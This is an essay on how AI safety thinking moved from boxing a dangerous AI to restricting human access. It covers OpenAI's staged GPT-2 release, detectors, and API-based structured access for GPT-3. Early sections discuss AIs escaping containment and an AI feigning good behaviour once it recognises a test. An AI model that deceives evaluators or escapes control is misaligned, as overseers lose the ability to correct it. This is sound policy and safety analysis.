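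In one respect the proof makes containment look easier than it is. It assumes that everyone agrees which procedure is harmful, so the only doubt is whether the program will reach it. In a real laboratory, the harmful step might be a sentence on a screen that leads a tired engineer to make a mistake. To recognise it, the detector would have to predict the engineer's behaviour as well as the program's. CSER accepted that a complex AI could have unforeseen consequences, even if no theorem proved them impossible to foresee.

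### The case for an imperfect box

Chalmers still thought boxes were useful, despite the failure of his ideal. He thought it almost hopeless to confine a vastly superhuman machine to a virtual world, but expected the method to work for a while on earlier and weaker systems. Researchers could study these systems before giving them any control over the real world. If they disliked what they saw, they could leave the systems in isolation or slow down the simulation. Slowing it down would also remove the speed advantage that Vinge had given his prisoner. Chalmers thought starting in a virtual world was almost certainly safer than starting with robots.

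Babcock and colleagues agreed with Vinge that confinement could not work in the long run. They wanted containers so that developers could safely test an AI while working on giving it good values and a willingness to accept correction. An AI with both would not need a box, but developers were unlikely to get either right on the first attempt. In an article by Yuan (2021), Alfonseca asked whether it was possible to control a human being in all circumstances. It is not, but partial controls such as locks on bank vaults are still worthwhile.

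Unlike a bank, which has a fair idea of what burglars can do, the developers of a new AI may not know what it can do until they have tested it. A box strong enough for a weak system gives little protection if the system turns out to be stronger than expected. Babcock and colleagues therefore wanted a container to hold an AGI significantly more intelligent than its makers had planned for. This requirement pushes developers back towards the heavier measures that competition discourages.

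Test results from such a box also need careful interpretation. If an AI sets off an alarm by trying to get through a barrier, its developers have definite evidence about its behaviour while other barriers remain. If it behaves well for a month, it may be safe, or it may have recognised the test and be waiting for a better opportunity. Good behaviour is stronger evidence of safety if the AI cannot tell a test from ordinary use, but this is difficult to arrange for a system capable enough to need boxing.

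## Concern moves from the machine to its users (2015 to 2018)

Babcock and colleagues designed their containers for a laboratory that would keep its most advanced system to itself during testing. By contrast, when OpenAI launched as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, it said in its founding statement that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). It would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world.

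In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom quotes the reason that Elon Musk, one of the laboratory's two chairmen, gave an interviewer at the time. Musk thought the best defence against the misuse of AI was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI", so that no small group could have a superpower that others lacked. He already feared people more than machines, but at first this fear was a reason to make AI widely available.

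In private, the founders had allowed for exceptions. Three weeks before the announcement, Sam Altman told his co-chairman, Musk, by email that the laboratory's bylaws would require the board's consent before it released any technology that might endanger humanity. On 2 January 2016, Musk forwarded a message from a critic who thought open-sourcing AI might make the world less safe. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, replied that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that the name OpenAI meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued the company.

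Sutskever was worried about a hard takeoff, in which an AI improves so quickly that nobody has time to intervene. He thought that if a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build the unsafe one. He still thought sharing everything was right for the time being, because it helped with recruitment. His email combines the old fear of a machine getting out of control with the new fear of the person who would build it.

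Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, found the same two fears among AI safety researchers. Many feared that a single company would create an AGI and choose its values alone, and others feared what people would do with an AGI if its code were public. She thought releasing all the code would be extremely unsafe, since anyone with enough computing power could run it, and it would be difficult to shut the program down or stop it from copying itself across the internet.

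Krakovna's compromise was to decide separately whether to publish each part of the research. Papers and data were less dangerous than code, because it is hard to reconstruct a working program from them. A laboratory could also publish the objective function, the code that defines the system's goal, and withhold the code that makes the system good at achieving it. The public could then check the goal without being able to run the system.

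Bostrom distinguished the control problem, which is how to design an AI that does what its designers intend, from the political problem, which is how to get the people it empowers to use it for the common good. If every laboratory has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them stay close to the leader. As Musk hoped, this makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits, but it also leaves the leader less time for safety work. If an AI needs six months of that work after the rest of it is finished, a developer two years ahead of its rivals can do it and stay ahead, while a developer one month ahead would lose its lead to someone less careful.

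Vinge had already argued that competition favours the more dangerous machine. Bostrom added that publishing research narrows the gap between competitors. He also doubted that many AIs in many hands would keep one another in check, since AIs built from the same public code might share the same flaw. Still, he expected more openness to do mostly good in the short term, and thought openness about safety methods and goals was plausibly good in the long term as well, so he did not conclude that laboratories should be secretive in general.

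### The Malicious Use report and the Charter

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covered only cases in which a person or organisation uses AI, or tampers with it, to harm the security of others. Its 26 authors came from universities, research institutes and companies, including three from OpenAI. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. They left out uncontrollable machines and contrasted their subject with AI safety research, which is about harm that nobody intended.

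Brundage and colleagues' main argument was that AI would reduce the human labour needed for an attack. A criminal who wants to trick a particular person into opening a harmful email has to research the victim and write a convincing message, which limits how many people he can attack. If software does the research and writing, he can attack thousands, and people without his skills can do the same. They expected similar changes in drone attacks and in propaganda that uses forged video.

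Publishing every new method would give such people better tools. Brundage and colleagues stressed the benefits of open research, but suggested that researchers might assess the risks of some work before publishing it, or share it only with organisations that met certain standards. They also suggested "central access licensing", in which customers use a system through an API or similar service instead of receiving a copy. The provider could forbid harmful uses in its terms and limit how fast each customer worked, so that sending fraudulent emails in bulk became unprofitable.

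Brundage and colleagues also listed the weaknesses of central access: an attacker might be able to reconstruct the system from its answers, and the provider might misuse it. Some participants at the workshop behind the report, held in Oxford in February 2017, thought concentrated power was the greatest threat from AI. Brundage and colleagues also expected well-funded attackers to obtain withheld code by espionage, so they thought secrecy would work better against less capable ones. One idea from the workshop was a chip that would prevent anyone from copying a trained model off it without first deleting the original, so the number of copies would stay constant. This anticipated later efforts to protect weights.

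Two months later, in April 2018, OpenAI published its Charter, which made Sutskever's private expectation public. OpenAI still published most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", without specifying those concerns. The Charter also promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power, and expressed worry that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for safety precautions. The promise reflects a fear of users, while the worry about a race is closer to Bostrom's fear that a careless developer will lose control of a machine.

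### Borrowing from software security and biology

Brundage and colleagues recommended borrowing methods from fields with more experience of research that can do harm, such as computer security. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and allows time, often about a month, for the maker to write a correction (a patch) and send it to users before publishing the flaw. The secrecy is temporary because the patch makes the published information much less useful to attackers.

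In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argued that AI researchers had borrowed too much from this practice. It works for software because programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves, so secrecy would not have protected anyone for long. Other fields lack these advantages. In 2003, a researcher published a method for working out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to abandon the master-key system, which would have been expensive for hotel and office owners.

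A program that writes convincing lies is more like the master key than the software flaw, because it exploits readers' trust, which no patch can fix. Brundage and colleagues themselves expected protecting people from manipulation to be much harder than protecting computers from attack. With no patch to wait for, a developer who delays publication has no obvious date to end the delay. This favours arrangements that can last indefinitely, such as central access.

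Biologists have more experience with dangers that may have no remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that research on making a new virus helps defenders very little if nobody can develop a vaccine. Brundage and colleagues used biologists' debate over how much gain-of-function research to publish as their model. In this research, scientists make an organism more dangerous in order to understand it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) also drew on biology, and compared controlled access to AI with how laboratories that make DNA to order have to check that a customer is not trying to make a weapon.

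Brundage and colleagues also mentioned the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which scientists make by combining genetic material from different organisms. The conference led to a temporary halt to some experiments and prompted research on biological containment, which keeps dangerous organisms inside the laboratory. Such containment closely resembles boxing, but their proposals on openness drew on the biologists' rules for publishing.

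These discussions gave rise to publication norms, AI researchers' term for conventions about when and how to publish research that others could misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe proposed comparing how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. It gives the most help to attackers who have the skill to use a discovery but could not have made it themselves. They also rejected the common excuse that someone else would soon publish the same result, arguing that a researcher should ask which decision she would want everyone in her field to make.

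### How the restriction turned around

Access restriction controls who may use an AI system and how. Its threat model is the opposite of boxing's on all four questions.

| | Boxing | Access restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the feared party? | The AI | People who want to use it |
| What does the restriction protect? | People, from the AI | The AI, from people who would misuse, alter or copy it, and so also their victims |
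| Where does the barrier stand? | Around the AI, to keep it in | Around the AI, to keep unapproved people out |
| What counts as failure? | The AI gets out | The wrong person gets in, or leaves with a copy |

The barrier might surround the same computer in both cases, but the gatekeeper who had to refuse the machine in Yudkowsky's game has to refuse certain people under central access, while letting everyone else use the machine.

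A more intelligent AI is harder to box because it can find more ways to escape. Its intelligence does not make it easier for criminals to gain access, but it does make the AI more useful to them, so they will try harder. Developers can even make the AI part of the barrier by training it to refuse dangerous requests. People boxing an AI could not rely on such refusals, because they assume that it may be working against them.

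The wrong person can gain access to an AI and the AI can escape in the same incident. This would happen if a careless person obtained the code for Krakovna's AGI and ran it, and the AGI then spread across the internet.

### Why the concern moved

Writers on misuse in these years explained why it worried them, but they did not present this concern as a replacement for boxing. Explanations of the change therefore rely partly on inference.

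The AI systems of the time gave their makers little reason to build a box. Brundage and colleagues described programs that recognised images, generated faces and played Go. A program that generates faces has no plan that escaping would advance, but a fraudster could use the faces. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged the fear of accidents with highly capable systems, but wrote that current AI fell short of that level. They also imagined that people might one day give dangerous goals to powerful systems with a "just add your own goals" property, whereas earlier writers had expected the machine to have a goal of its own. The lack of goal-directed machines may also have turned other researchers towards misuse, but the report shows only what Brundage and colleagues chose to study. If this explanation is right, the case for boxes should become stronger again once AI systems begin to pursue goals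 over long periods.

Pessimism about boxing may have contributed as well. By 2016, Vinge, Chalmers, and Alfonseca and colleagues had all argued against relying on a box to hold a superintelligence, and any box strict enough to be worth trying seemed too restrictive for the system inside to be useful. This could explain why researchers lost interest in boxes, but it doesn't explain their new interest in users, because someone who believes that no box can hold a superintelligence has more reason to work on its goals than on who can use it.

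Governments and companies could act against misuse immediately, but not against a superintelligence that did not exist. Brundage and colleagues openly gave this ability to act as a reason for focusing on misuse. They addressed recommendations to both policymakers and researchers and said that people could follow them at once. They had a recent example in deepfakes, which appeared in late 2017 when people began using AI to put other people's faces into pornographic videos. Reddit and other websites cracked down on them. This did not eliminate the videos, but Brundage and colleagues thought it had probably slowed their spread.

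Closed access also earned money. Companies were already selling image recognition and similar services through central access when Brundage and colleagues suggested using the same arrangement for security. The researchers warned companies not to cite misuse as an excuse for secrecy when the real motive was competition, and asked anyone who restricted research to explain why publicly.

It is harder to tell how far money influenced OpenAI. The company says it realised in early 2017 that it would need billions of dollars a year, and decided late that year to create a for-profit business. Sutskever wrote his email about a year before that realisation, which suggests that the idea of publishing less did not begin with the need for revenue. But OpenAI released the email to defend itself against a lawsuit in which, as Fortune (2024) reported, Musk called the company a "closed-source de facto subsidiary"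 of Microsoft. The email also does not specify how much the company would withhold or when, and the need for revenue could have affected both.

Commercial interest sometimes favoured openness. Bostrom noted that talented researchers preferred employers who let them publish, because publications built their reputations, and Sutskever made the same point. A laboratory with no product gains much from openness and loses little, but this changes once it has a model customers will pay for.

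### Whether access restriction descended from boxing

The two ideas had people in common. Yampolskiy, who had worked on leakproofing and on the containment guidelines, co-wrote the Malicious Use report, whose acknowledgements include Bostrom and Drexler. Krakovna thanked János Kramár, who co-wrote the containment guidelines, for his comments on her essay. Shevlane, who gave structured access its fullest early description, thanked Bostrom and Drexler and cited work by both.

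These connections make it likely that the people who developed access restriction knew about boxing, but they do not show that anyone adapted one into the other. Shevlane cites *Superintelligence*, the book in which Bostrom classified boxes and tripwires, but he cites it on how economic or geopolitical competition can lead people to make AI systems more dangerous. He presents his proposal as a revision of publication norms, in which researchers would ask how to arrange access to the technology rather than which information to publish. He traces it back through the debate about publishing to software security and biology.

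Boxing had also borrowed from computer security, through Lampson's confinement problem, while the Malicious Use report drew on the field's later practices for handling dangerous discoveries. This common source could explain much of the resemblance between the two ideas, even if neither came from the other.

Researchers continued to write about boxing after concern about misuse had grown. Armstrong and O'Rorke published their work on oracles in 2017, and Alfonseca and colleagues published the final version of their proof in 2021. In online discussions, some people still defended boxes as a temporary measure that might gain a few months or years. Yampolskiy published on both subjects, with the containment guidelines in 2017 and the report on malicious use in 2018.

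## OpenAI releases GPT-2 in stages (2019)

OpenAI predicted in its Charter that safety concerns would reduce what it published, and within a year they did. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a language model that the laboratory had decided not to publish "due to our concerns about malicious applications of the technology".

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, about 1/1,900 as many as Kimi K3. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, which the company found by following links that Reddit users had upvoted. If someone typed an opening, GPT-2 could continue it for a page or more. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, about half of its attempts were reasonable. It repeated itself, changed the subject abruptly and sometimes described fires burning under water.

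OpenAI thought people might use a model like GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, fill social media with abuse, or automate spam and fraudulent emails. It had already fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews so that a user could ask for a review with a chosen star rating. Apart from a concern about biased text, every danger OpenAI named came from people who wanted to deceive or harass others, not from GPT-2 acting on its own.

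OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data. It published a technical paper, code for generating text, and a version of the model with 124 million parameters, less than a twelfth of the full size. Krakovna had suggested deciding separately whether to publish each part of a project, and OpenAI applied this idea to different sizes of the same model. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and expected only to limit how many organisations could do so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences.

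### Four sizes in nine months

In February, OpenAI promised another public discussion in six months but did not promise any further releases. It announced a policy of staged release in May, when it published the second size of GPT-2.

| 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A technical paper and code for generating text |
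| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes, and the two larger models for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing unpublished models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

OpenAI's earliest posts gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.

In a staged release, the developer publishes a small version of the model and watches how people use it. Meanwhile, selected partners study the larger versions, and other researchers use samples of text from those versions to build detectors. The developer then decides whether to publish the next size. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the purpose as buying time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

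Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily different users could get coherent text from each model size, how much work a person still had to do to produce that text, and how soon someone else might publish an equivalent model. It judged that many groups could already train a model as good as the 355-million-parameter version, so withholding that version would achieve little.

By August, OpenAI had given four research partners access to the full model. Cornell University studied how readily people believed its text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism examined how extremists could use it. The University of Oregon looked for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors still worked on text from fine-tuned versions of the model.

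OpenAI chose these partners itself. Partners chosen this way have a reason to be tactful, since the developer might withdraw their access after an embarrassing finding. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes instead that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access.

Staged release also relies on evidence from harm that has already begun. OpenAI said in August that misuse of the 774-million-parameter model might change its plan to publish the full one. It could then have cancelled the full release, but it could not have recalled the smaller model. The method therefore works best if misuse of a smaller model appears early, does limited damage and resembles the likely misuse of the larger one.

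### What the tests found

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell asked people whether news articles were credible. In one group, 72 per cent found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had helped to generate the GPT-2 samples and selected some of them, as a propagandist probably would, so GPT-2 might have done worse without human help.

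In a later Cornell survey, respondents rated the credibility of text from three sizes of GPT-2 on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter model scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72, and the full model 6.91. Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the first raised the score by 0.65 points and the second by only 0.19. OpenAI said the small second gain made it more inclined to publish the full model.

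This reasoning depends on what was already public. The full model gave a propagandist little in November because he could already download one nearly as convincing, but the same release in February would have given him much more. A developer that judges each stage only by what it adds to the previous one could publish, in small steps, a model it would have refused to publish all at once. The credibility scores also don't measure everything that matters to a propagandist, such as how many drafts he must discard to get a usable one.

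The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on writing from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could generate propaganda for each. This showed that an extremist group could do the same, though not that any group had. It also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's staged release, since this kind of fine-tuning requires the weights and OpenAI published a set of them at every stage.

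OpenAI built its own detector by training a smaller language model to distinguish GPT-2's text from the web pages in GPT-2's training data. It detected about 95 per cent of the full model's text. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate in real use.

To see why 95 per cent accuracy is too low, suppose a website receives a million articles, 10,000 of them written by machines. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds catches 9,500 of the machine-written articles but also wrongly flags 49,500 written by people, so about five of every six flagged articles are written by people. At 99.9 per cent, it catches 9,990 and wrongly flags 990. These figures assume that nobody tries to evade the detector. OpenAI warned that a forger could generate many articles and keep those that passed, or could fine-tune the model,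 which made detection less accurate. OpenAI concluded that websites would also need human judgement and information about where a text came from.

In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence" of misuse. It had found people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and fraudulent emails, but no sign that they had written code to produce either. It admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. Competent spammers hide their methods, and the detectors available at the time could not reliably identify text written by GPT-2.

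It is unclear whether OpenAI was right to wait. The lack of known misuse could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was never very useful to criminals. These explanations are hard to separate because there is no comparable case in which the full model was released in February. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement, later reflected on how little anyone can know about the timing and severity of imagined risks. Willison (2024) noted that Clark considered this a serious problem when people use such risks to justify present policy, but still supported the announcement's call for governments to monitor AI more systematically.

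### Publicity and the cost to researchers

Some critics suspected that OpenAI had raised the alarm for publicity. Its announcement ended with an invitation to apply for jobs, and withholding the model certainly attracted more attention than publishing another research paper would have. By November, the story was familiar enough for The Next Web to title an article *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

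The phrase "too dangerous to release" does not appear in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, which described the model's failures as well as its successes and expressed doubt about the decision to withhold the full model. OpenAI also wanted attention for its openly stated aim of starting a debate about publication. Its motives may have been mixed. Its public release of the full model in November is evidence against a plan to keep GPT-2 as a commercial secret, but it is compatible with a wish for publicity.

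The harm to other researchers is easier to establish. *OpenAI*, an article in the online AI magazine The Gradient, called for the model's release and accused the laboratory of ending its "love affair with open source". At the time, researchers were increasingly adapting large language models that others had trained to new tasks, but they could not do this with the full GPT-2. They also had trouble checking OpenAI's results, because the laboratory had given few details of how it cleaned its training data.

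Eric Zelikman defended OpenAI's decision in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, published in The Gradient. Critics had compared GPT-2 to Photoshop, which also makes forgery easier, but Zelikman answered that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never depended so heavily on social media for the truth. OpenAI made the restriction less of an obstacle to research by sharing the larger models with partners and publishing about 250,000 samples for each model and setting. Researchers could use the samples to study what a model writes or to train a detector, but not to adapt the model to another task.

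Not everyone who favoured release was confident about it. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which the teaching organisation fast.ai posted the day after the announcement, focused on the case for publishing because that side had received little thoughtful attention. Its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have published.

### Two students copy GPT-2

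In August 2019, soon after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. Neither had previous experience of language modelling. Google provided the cloud computing, which Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* to be worth about $50,000. Training more slowly on less convenient machines would have cost less.

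The two graduate students collected web pages through Reddit links, as OpenAI had, and adapted the code of Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. Their copy performed about as well as the original on most of the prediction tests they tried. They had tried several times to ask GPT-2's developers for details, without success. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to reproduce, and that because so many people could reproduce it, publishing a copy was a reasonable first step towards defending against abuse. Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2* reported that the pair also wanted to show that such work did not require a rich, elite laboratory.

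Their success shows that withholding GPT-2 could not have kept similar models from the public for long. OpenAI had said as much in February and had aimed only to gain time. It gained about six months. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had yet publicly released a full-size model. Hugging Face had decided against releasing a large version of its conversational model, and AI21 Labs had published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. Other developers' restraint therefore contributed to the delay, along with the difficulty of the work.

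Part of that difficulty was tedious engineering. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, an account of another attempt, complains at length about Google's confusing documentation and error messages. Published code removes such obstacles, as Grover's did for the Brown students, and falling prices also make replication easier. By May 2024, the programmer Andrej Karpathy could train a model equivalent to the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20, according to Willison.

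### The defence that needs the model

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) made a different argument for release in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, that defenders needed the generator. They built Grover, which writes whole news articles from details such as a headline and the name of a website. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, like GPT-2, and took two weeks and about $25,000 to train. Readers rated the trustworthiness of human-written propaganda at 2.19 out of 3 on average, and at 2.42 after Grover rewrote it.

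Grover's developers then tested which programs could detect its articles. Each detector learned from 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, and classified 8,000 more. The best existing detectors were right 73 per cent of the time, while a detector made from Grover itself was right 92 per cent.

Zellers and colleagues suggested that this was because of how Grover generated text. To avoid nonsense, it sampled each word from only the most likely candidates, which together had, for example, 96 per cent of the probability. People occasionally use words from the other 4 per cent. If each word in a human passage has a 0.96 chance of avoiding that group, a passage of 100 words has a 0.96¹⁰⁰ chance of avoiding it throughout, or about 1.7 per cent, whereas Grover's articles always avoid it. To detect this difference, a detector needs to identify the words Grover would have excluded, which another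 copy of Grover can do well.

Grover's detector won partly because it had 1.5 billion parameters, far more than its rivals. When Grover and a detector made from GPT-2 each had about 355 million, Grover's lead shrank to roughly nine percentage points. This helps the case for releasing the largest generator, because the small versions OpenAI had published would make weaker detectors.

Other results in the same study suggest that samples and a similar model could provide much of the defence without the original weights. When a detector had 16 to 256 articles by the largest Grover to learn from, adding articles by the next-largest Grover raised its accuracy from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to around 78 per cent. A detector trained on Grover's articles also recognised the full GPT-2's news articles 96 per cent of the time.

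The argument also does not require giving everybody the generator. A social media company can run a detector without sharing it, while a forger who has the detector can test articles against it until one passes. OpenAI acknowledged this danger when it published its own detector. Grover's developers at first gave the larger versions only to researchers. In *Why We Released Grover*, Zellers (2019) suggested that for dangerous models, other researchers could study code from a smaller version and reviewers could vote on whether to publish the weights. The case for detection at least partly persuaded OpenAI, which gave it as a reason for releasing the full GPT-2 in November.

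### Model size as a control

OpenAI had shown that a developer could withhold a working model because of what its users might do, and others had followed its example when they could still have published first. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that staged release caused debate but that some researchers still recommended it. The same paper describes how a model can leak before its planned release. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, before the company had published them. A developer that plans to publish in stages has to protect the unreleased versions from theft or leaks, even if it intends to publish them eventually.

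OpenAI limited what the public could do with GPT-2 at each stage by limiting the size of the model it released. Shevlane later classed this as selective disclosure, since people received some versions and not others. Limiting the size affected all users, whatever their purpose. The 124-million-parameter version wrote worse propaganda than the full model, but it was also worse for a novelist looking for ideas or a researcher testing translation. In 2026, developers staged releases by type of user instead.

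The handicap may even have hurt honest users more. A spammer who sends a million messages needs only a few to work and can discard any that contain mistakes, such as fires burning under water, but someone who wants a reliable writing assistant has to correct every mistake.

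## Access through an interface, and the theory of structured access (2020 to 2022)

OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes, but it did not publish any version of its much larger successor, GPT-3. Instead, on 11 June 2020, it opened an API that let customers use GPT-3 on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI (2020) described the API as a "text in, text out" interface, in which a customer's program sent a passage of text, called a prompt, and received a continuation. To get a particular kind of answer, the customer could put a few examples in the prompt or fine-tune the model on a larger set. This arrangement was close to the central access licensing that Brundage and colleagues had suggested two years earlier.

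### Who could use GPT-3, and for what

Customers needed OpenAI's approval first to join a private trial and again, through a production review, before offering an application to the public. VentureBeat reported that the trial was free for two months and open only to qualified customers. In the production review, reviewers asked how risky the application was, who would use it and how its owner would deal with misuse. They were most wary of open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text on any subject. An owner could make an application safer by limiting the length or subject of its text, filtering the text, or having a person check it.

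According to Shevlane, OpenAI sorted uses into three groups. It considered some generally safe, such as picking out the keywords in a passage, and prohibited others, such as writing spam. It judged the rest, such as writing social media posts, case by case. The limits were not always clear to customers. In February 2021, according to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), the company clarified that it did not allow programs for generating tweets and Instagram posts.

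Some of the rules were very specific. In *Confused with the use case guideline*, a developer on OpenAI's forum quoted a rule under which OpenAI sometimes approved programs for summarising text if they accepted at most 150 tokens, about a paragraph, and filtered out unsafe content. After the discussion, the developer thought it might be acceptable to submit 600 tokens in four pieces. Another rule, quoted in *Is mention of OpenAI/GPT-3 mandatory for an approved app?*, prohibited applications that misled people into thinking a human was replying.

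OpenAI gave three reasons for choosing an API over publication. Sales would help pay for its research. Few organisations except large companies could have afforded to run a published copy of GPT-3, so an API would make it available to smaller ones. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by restricting or withdrawing access, which it could not do with a published model.

The first two reasons would have favoured an API even for a harmless model. But the need for revenue does not explain why OpenAI refused some paying uses, or why it kept a waiting list until November 2021. OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for the API by September 2020, when it also licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020). OpenAI (2021) credited better safeguards for ending the waiting list, but a shortage of computing power could explain some of the delay, so the list is only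 modest evidence that safety mattered.

OpenAI could change its rules, which was a risk for its customers. In *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, another forum discussion, a developer complained that new restrictions had prohibited an application halfway through its development.

### One request, from the key to the log

When a student types a question into a homework application that runs on an API like OpenAI's, several checks take place before the student gets an answer. The description here is based mostly on 2025 and 2026 documentation from OpenAI and from Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. The checks were simpler for GPT-3's first customers.

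The application's owner has an account with the company that runs the model (the provider) and a key, a secret string of characters that the application attaches to every request. The provider's server checks the key before running the model, so it can reject requests from banned customers and people without an account. Someone who has downloaded a model can run it without anyone's permission.

The key identifies the application but not the student, so OpenAI recommends adding a safety identifier, such as a scrambled form of the student's username. If the student misuses the model, OpenAI can trace the activity to that person and is less likely to cut off the whole application.

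The server also limits how many requests an account can make. At 60 requests a minute, a spammer would need more than 11 days to generate a million messages. With a downloaded model, the only limit is the speed of the spammer's own chips.

A classifier then checks the question. Microsoft's classifiers look for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rate each on four levels of severity. The provider can block the question before it reaches the model, and can improve the classifier when people find a way past it. Someone running a downloaded model can leave the classifier out.

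If the question passes, the model generates an answer. The provider decides which version runs, whereas downloaded copies of a faulty version keep working as long as anyone wants to use them.

A provider can also check the model's output. OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) describes a filter that classified text as safe, sensitive or unsafe. OpenAI set it to err on the side of caution, which meant it flagged harmless text more often. Application owners could use the filter but could leave it off while experimenting. One owner reported on the forum that a test chatbot without the filter had said it was not racist to use a racist word. A provider that runs the filter on its own server does not have to rely on customers to switch it on.

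Finally, the provider records the exchange. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days, and these may include the prompt, the answer and the classifiers' results. Logs can reveal misuse that is not obvious from any single request. Microsoft looks at how often a customer's requests trigger the classifiers, how serious the content is and whether the misuse seems deliberate. It treats repeated jailbreaks, or attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards, as a sign of intent.

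An AI model may review the flagged exchanges, and a Microsoft employee may examine the unclear cases. If they confirm the abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually has a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft may suspend or end the customer's access if the abuse is severe or continues.

Suspending accounts makes an imperfect filter much more effective. Suppose a filter blocks 99 of every 100 attempts to get a forbidden answer, and each attempt is independent. Someone who can try 300 times has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the provider closes the account after the tenth blocked attempt, the chance falls to just under 10 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰). The person might open another account, so the provider also needs some way to recognise returning customers. Nobody would count the attempts on a downloaded model, even if its filter were impossible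 to remove.

Logging conflicts with privacy. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises eligible API customers not to keep their prompts or answers after processing them. Safeguards compatible with this promise had examined each interaction separately, but OpenAI warned that some serious risks might be visible only across several interactions. In August 2026, it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect these risks while keeping the promise.

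By monitoring how people used GPT-3, OpenAI found kinds of misuse it had not expected. With GPT-2, which it had published, it could only look for signs of misuse from outside. By March 2022, it had detected and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). The company had focused mostly on political disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and role-playing of racist fantasies.

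OpenAI had also limited the length of GPT-3's answers, because people running earlier propaganda campaigns had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study found that these limits had little effect on how often users broke the rules, and OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater danger. If OpenAI had published the model, it would have had no comparable record of use to correct its assumptions.

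Even with an API, the provider can fail to detect misuse. When a user called apc shared a summary of Shevlane's proposal on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing AI safety, a commenter replied that monitoring could be labour-intensive and that people with a prohibited purpose had an incentive to hide it.

### A model as information and as a tool

Toby Shevlane's main early example of structured access was GPT-3. Under structured access, a developer lets people use a model but controls how they use it and prevents them from modifying or copying it. Shevlane's theory begins with the fact that a model is both information and a tool. The information is a file that people can inspect, copy and share. When the file runs on a suitable computer, it is also a tool that can write the end of an essay or sort social media posts by political category. A developer can let people use the tool without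 giving them the file. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

Structured access needs two kinds of control. One kind, use controls, determines who may use the model and for what. A developer can build these into the software or into the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer who doesn't want people to use a language model for medical diagnosis could remove medical text from its training data, or vet users and refuse those who want to diagnose patients. Removing the text would also make the model less useful to a medical student or a novelist. Vetting leaves the model's abilities intact but depends on users telling the truth about their plans.

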